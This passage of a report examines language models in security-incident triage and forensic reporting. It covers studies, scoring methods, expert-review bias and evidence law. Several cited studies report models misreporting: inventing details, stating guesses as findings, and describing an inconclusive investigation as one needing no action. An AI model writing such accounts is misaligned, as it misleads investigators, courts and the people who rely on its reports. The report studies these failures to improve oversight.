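Measuring skill loss would require following the same analysts over time. A SOC could test new analysts when they start, and again after six and twelve months, on comparable sets of alerts that they investigate without the model. It could then compare their results with those of colleagues who work some shifts without the model. Those colleagues could use these shifts for the random audits, which need people who can investigate an alert on their own.

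## When a verdict becomes a forensic conclusion

A SOC uses a triage verdict to decide what to do next, and someone can reverse it the following day. A forensic conclusion goes to people outside the SOC, such as managers, insurers, regulators and sometimes a court. It states what happened, when, by what route and with what certainty, and must identify the evidence so that others can check it. At the wholesaler, the verdict on Friday's alert would be "escalate". The conclusion would be that someone other than the accountant used the accountant's password at 22:14 on Monday, reached the domain controller on Tuesday and sent out 60 gigabytes on Thursday. Escalating the alert could still be correct even if one or more of those details were wrong.

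Much of this work is timeline analysis, which uses events and their timestamps to reconstruct the sequence of an incident (Loumachi, Ghanem and Ferrag, 2025, *Advancing Cyber Incident Timeline Analysis Through Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Large Language Models*). Software that only gives a verdict omits this reconstruction. In *From Alert to Evidence*, a SANS paper on AI agents in forensic triage, Blackard (2026) notes that many AI tools can summarise alerts or offer a single set of observations, but investigations usually need more than a static summary. The cloud framework that Alharthi and Kawaminami Garcia tested on one Azure machine uses the model's classification as "final evidence" of whether an attack occurred.

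### A correct verdict with a false account

Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, studied how investigations are written up at Google. They took 50 real incidents from 2022 and 2023, each with a summary by a human analyst. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, everything in each ticket except that summary and had it write its own. Fifteen analysts compared the two versions without being told which was which.

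In 211 comparisons, the analysts preferred the human summary 61% of the time. They pointed out factual errors in the model's summary in 42% of comparisons and missing details in 35%. About four analysts judged each incident, so the same error could be counted more than once. The analysts mentioned errors only to explain their choice, so they may have left some out. The model is also several generations old.

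Many of the errors would not change the verdict. One summary implied that security software had blocked some malware before it could run, but the first stage had run and the software had stopped only the second. The verdict "malware incident" is correct either way, but a team that believes nothing ran may not look for what the first stage left behind. Another summary presented a guess about how a key had leaked as fact. A third said that the project's owner was working to improve security, which the ticket did not mention.

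The human summaries, by contrast, often left out relevant details that the model's version included. Analysts credited the model's version with such details in 41% of comparisons, and criticised the facts in the human version in only 4%. A reader who knows what a report should contain can spot an omission more easily than an invented detail, which looks the same as a real one.

The model's drafts can also express the wrong degree of certainty. One described an "intrusion attempt" against a cloud project. The analyst who edited it wrote that the attacker had compromised a virtual machine, which was running the WannaCrypt malware, and had "most likely" got in through a weak administrator password. The edited version is more definite about the break-in and less definite about the route, to match the evidence for each.

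### When a missing log becomes a finding

In another of the Google incidents, the investigation ended for lack of supporting data, according to the closing note. The model had this note in its input but wrote that the ticket had been closed because no action was needed. This presented an inconclusive investigation as one that had found no cause for concern.

The same thing can happen more subtly when a search finds nothing. Suppose the wholesaler's firewall keeps its records for 24 hours and an investigator starts work on Saturday morning. A search for large outgoing transfers returns nothing, because the firewall has already overwritten Thursday's records. The investigator could truthfully write "We found no evidence of data theft", but many readers will take that to mean that no data was stolen, which would be false.

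As with the empty searches in ALERT-BENCH, finding nothing is evidence of absence only if the search would probably have found the thing if it were there. A conclusion about absence therefore has to name the log, the period it covers and the search. For the wholesaler, it could read: "The firewall's records from Friday 09:00 to Saturday 09:00 show no large transfer. Earlier records no longer exist." From this wording, the wholesaler can see that it may still have to warn its customers. Airbus Protect also acknowledged in its report that its logs were limited.

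### Scoring a report by its wording

Most tests of language models in security score a verdict, which a program can compare with a label. A written account is harder to score. In *Towards a standardized methodology and dataset for evaluating LLM-based digital forensic timeline analysis*, Studiawan, Breitinger and Scanlon (2025) propose a method inspired by NIST's tool-testing programme, which breaks forensic work into separate functions and tests each one. They recommend BLEU and ROUGE, two measures from machine translation and summarisation that compare the model's text with a reference text.

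BLEU measures how many of the model's word sequences also occur in the reference:

BLEU = BP × exp(Σ wₙ log pₙ),

where pₙ is the share of the model's n-word sequences that match, and wₙ is the weight for that length. With the usual equal weights for one to four words, this is the geometric mean of four shares. BP is a penalty for short texts. It equals 1 if the model's text is longer than the reference, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the length of the reference and c the length of the model's text. ROUGE-N works in the other direction and gives the share of the reference's N-word sequences that the model reproduced.

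Suppose this is the reference for the wholesaler: "The attacker logged on to the remote desktop server with the accountant's account at 22:14 on Monday. The attacker then scanned the internal network and connected to the file server on Tuesday." One model copies this but changes the time to 02:14. A second copies it but changes "accountant's" to "administrator's". A third states every fact correctly in its own words: "At 22:14 on Monday, an intruder entered the remote desktop server using the accountant's account. A scan of the internal network followed, and on Tuesday the intruder reached the file server."

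| Model's report | Factual error | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | Wrong time | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| **Second** | Wrong account | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| **Third** | None | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.42 |

The report with the wrong time and the report with the wrong account both have far higher BLEU scores than the correct one. I calculated these scores ignoring capitals and punctuation and counting each timestamp as one word. The wrong time would send an investigator to the wrong part of the log, and the wrong account could cast suspicion on an innocent administrator. In a copied report of 1,000 words, a single wrong time would leave BLEU above 0.99.

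Studiawan and colleagues acknowledge that the measures assess wording, not meaning. To limit the problem, they chose tasks with largely fixed answers and asked for output in a set format. They tested ChatGPT-4o on about 2,000 lines from the timeline of one Windows 11 machine. In the test scenario, which involved no intrusion, a user installed Firefox, searched for a tutorial on SQL injection (a way of attacking databases) and shut the machine down.

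Studiawan and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT could turn low-level records into meaningful events. When it had to produce a single event by itself, its BLEU and ROUGE scores averaged 0.13. They averaged 1.00 when it could run a program written for that purpose, but the same program had produced the reference answers, which the researchers then checked by hand, so the perfect score shows mainly that ChatGPT can run a program. When it had to extract several kinds of event, the average was 0.78, partly because it listed correct events in a different order. The researchers conclude that ChatGPT did worse than rules or search patterns used with a human investigator.

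They are adding BERTScore, which takes account of meaning. This should help with the third report in the example but may not help much with the first, since two sentences that differ only in a time are also close in meaning. Times, account names and machines need an exact, field-by-field comparison, which is closer to NIST's idea of testing one function at a time.

### Checking each claim against the records

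The alternative is to split a report into individual claims and look for the evidence behind each one. *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) did this for six reports that Gemini, Llama and Qwen models wrote about two Android phones. Of the 612 claims in the reports, a human-reviewed set of evidence supported 424, did not support 163 and contradicted four. Another four were overstated or incomplete, and the study excluded the remaining 17. Every label was independently rechecked, and disagreements were resolved before scoring.

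The first phone's data came from a public collection. The models received 2,192 reviewed records, and all three reported all 27 facts that the researchers had chosen to test completeness, so each would have scored 100% on those facts alone. But 125 of the 547 claims in the three reports, or 23% (own calculation), were unsupported. A reader could not confirm these claims from the evidence supplied, though they were not necessarily false.

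Citations of evidence varied even more. Gemini gave a valid citation in 168 of the 189 places that needed one, and Qwen in 145 of 189. Llama gave none in 135. Although all three models had recovered the same 27 facts, a reader could trace most of Gemini's account to its sources and none of Llama's.

For the second phone, the researchers supplied 65 rows of technical and contextual records with a rule that none of them justified a reportable finding. The models still made 65 claims, of which 38 were unsupported and one contradicted the evidence. Das and colleagues intended this as a stress test, not a typical case, but it is relevant to investigations with poor logs, where the right report may be very short. Each model had only one accepted report per case, which is too few to rank the three models reliably.

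A claim can also be true without being a supported finding. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, using saved logs of AI agents handling simulated bank accounts. Each agent had noted the inputs it relied on with short labels such as "in-3". A language model acting as investigator then had to identify the records those labels referred to. In one version of the test, the researchers withheld the table that connects labels to records, so in 28 of the 64 cases the only justified answer was that the evidence was insufficient.

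Claude Sonnet still named a record in 26 of those 28 cases, and it named the right one in 22. An evaluator with access to the full logs would normally mark those 22 answers correct. Yun and colleagues score them as unsupported and give credit for declining to answer. Supplying the table led to more supported answers, but renaming the labels did not reliably help.

These logs record the actions of AI agents, not break-ins, but the distinction also applies to the wholesaler. Suppose the source address of Tuesday's logon is missing from the file server's records. A model could still write that the attacker came from the remote desktop server, since attackers often move that way. That statement would be correct, but the report would present a guess as a finding, and the next such guess might be wrong.

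A valid reference does not guarantee a correct reading. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model* (2026), every item had an identifier that led back to its original source. The model extracted 40 of 42 items correctly, and the researchers discovered a misclassification only when they compared the results with those of Cellebrite, a commercial forensic tool. In *Sample-Efficient LLM-Based Detection of Malicious Web Server Logs with Forensically Explainable Reasoning*, Kneip, Le-Khac and Nguyen-Le (2026) treat reference and reading as separate requirements. An explanation must point to the specific parts of the log entry that led to the verdict, and it must name the type of attack correctly. These requirements apply to one web request at a time, so a conclusion about a whole incident also needs evidence that the events belong together.

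The three reports on the first phone contained about 180 claims each, so checking every claim in one report would take six hours at two minutes per claim. A reviewer who caught 90% of the roughly 42 unsupported claims would still miss about four (own calculation). Software can check whether a cited record exists and whether its time and account match the claim, leaving people to judge what the record means.

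### Expert review as a standard

Vendors and researchers usually answer doubts about such reports by saying that an expert will review them. This assumes that experts agree with one another and judge the evidence on its merits. Sunde and Dror tested both assumptions in *A hierarchy of expert performance (HEP) applied to digital forensics* (2021) by giving 53 digital forensic examiners the same evidence file. Some examiners also received background information suggesting that the suspect was guilty or innocent, while a control group received none.

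The background affected what the examiners found. Those given information pointing to innocence reported the fewest traces of evidence. Examiners given the same background also differed considerably in what they observed, how they interpreted it and what they concluded. The study did not test language models, and the file came from a fictional case about a suspect, not from a SOC. Still, the results are a reason not to treat one examiner's approval as proof that a report is correct.

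A model's draft is also background information, and it is more detailed than a hint about guilt. A reviewer who first reads that the attacker entered through the accountant's account will probably look for records that fit, and automation bias adds to the effect. No experiment has yet tested both biases together by giving forensic examiners a false report from a language model. As with triage verdicts, a second examiner can work from the records before reading the draft, at least for the claims that matter most.

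Editing does seem to improve the writing. In a later part of the Google study, analysts revised 75 of the model's drafts and reported that 44% needed at least moderate factual correction. Two other analysts then preferred the revised summaries to the original human ones in 77% of comparisons and the human ones in 11%, though they could prefer a summary without checking every statement in it. The revised versions were also longer, at a median of 345 characters against 264, which may explain part of their appeal. Editing took an average of 250 seconds and writing from scratch took 310, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

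To do more than approve a draft, a reviewer needs the original records behind each claim, the searches that found nothing and the explanations that remain open. For three claims about the wholesaler, that might look like this:

| Claim in the draft | Source record | Search that found nothing | Alternative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **An attacker used the accountant's account on Monday at 22:14** | Event 4624 on the remote desktop server, with the source address | Failed logons in the previous hour | The accountant was working late |
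| **The attacker stole customer contracts** | Firewall record of 60 gigabytes sent to an outside address | Records of opened files, which the file server didn't keep | The transfer contained other files |
| **The attacker took nothing else** | None | Other large transfers in the firewall's records from Monday to Friday | Data left in small amounts or by another route |

The table shows the reviewer where to start. A phone call to the accountant may settle the first claim. The second needs weaker wording unless copies of the files are found. The third should become a statement about the records searched. The list of searches should come from the software that ran them, not from text the model generates, and should include each query's exact text, time period and result.

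Forensic agents are becoming easier to obtain, so the need for such a file is more urgent. SANS is adding the two winners of its "Find Evil!" contest for autonomous agents to the SIFT Workstation, a free investigation toolkit with about 60,000 downloads a year. One judge singled out the entries' emphasis on evidence and reproducibility.

### Oversight and evidence law

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists these, and they include systems that law enforcement authorities, or others acting for them, use to evaluate the reliability of evidence in criminal cases. Article 14 requires designers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing them to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and remain aware of automation bias.

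A police force that uses a model to assess whether a log is trustworthy could therefore come under these rules. A wholesaler that uses a model to investigate its own network probably doesn't, even if it later gives the report to the police. The Act also exempts some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but it is unclear whether drafting a timeline is such a task.

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists safety components of critical digital infrastructure as high-risk, but recital 55 excludes components used solely for cybersecurity, so most SOC models will fall outside that category. Under the 2024 text, the duties on Annex III systems start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest, so the date that applies depends on the amended law.

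In August 2025, the US federal judiciary's rules committee published a proposed Rule 707 for comment. It would cover machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert witness. If the same statement from a human would count as expert testimony, the output would have to meet Rule 702's standards, including sufficient facts and a reliable method reliably applied. The proposal exempts simple scientific instruments. If an analyst testifies and relies on the model's report, Rule 702 applies to the analyst directly, and the opposing lawyer can ask how the analyst checked the report.

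Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required proof that a computer had been working properly before an English criminal court could rely on its records. Parliament repealed the section, and courts now presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Defendants often have to find that evidence without access to the system.

The Post Office cases showed that relying on faulty software can lead to wrongful convictions. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in post offices, many of them on the basis of shortfalls reported by Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software. Horizon had faults that could produce false shortfalls. Parliament quashed convictions by statute in 2024, and in January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on how criminal courts should treat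 evidence from software.

The presumption fits language models badly because it concerns whether a machine was working properly. A language model can run without any technical fault and still write that malware never ran when it did, so proof that the software was working would be little evidence that the account is true.

### Early deadlines and evidence of harm

Regulators often want an account before the investigation is complete. Under the EU's NIS2 directive, organisations in important sectors must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident. A fuller notification, with an initial assessment of severity and impact, is due within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. The early warning must say, where applicable, whether the organisation suspects a malicious act.

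An incident team does not need a finished conclusion on the first day. But after 24 hours of restoring servers, it may welcome a model's fluent draft, and later documents tend to repeat the claims in the first one, including any that were never verified. This risk is plausible but unmeasured. The team can limit it by marking each early claim as confirmed, suspected or unknown, and by recording which logs it has yet to examine.

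A talk abstract in the programme for Blue Team Con (2026), a conference for defenders, describes two ways a fabricated timeline entry could do harm. An organisation might leave a back door in its network, or it might clean up after an attack that never happened while the real one continues. The abstract gives no example of either happening.

There appears to be no published case in which a language model's forensic conclusion was shown to have harmed anyone. Trust in the Horizon software caused documented harm, but Horizon was an accounting system, and the Post Office's conduct caused much of the damage. The errors in the Google study are also documented, but they occurred in an experiment where analysts were looking for them. Some cases may have gone unrecognised in ordinary work, because a company that cleaned the wrong server after relying on a model's timeline might mistake the attacker's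 return for a second break-in.
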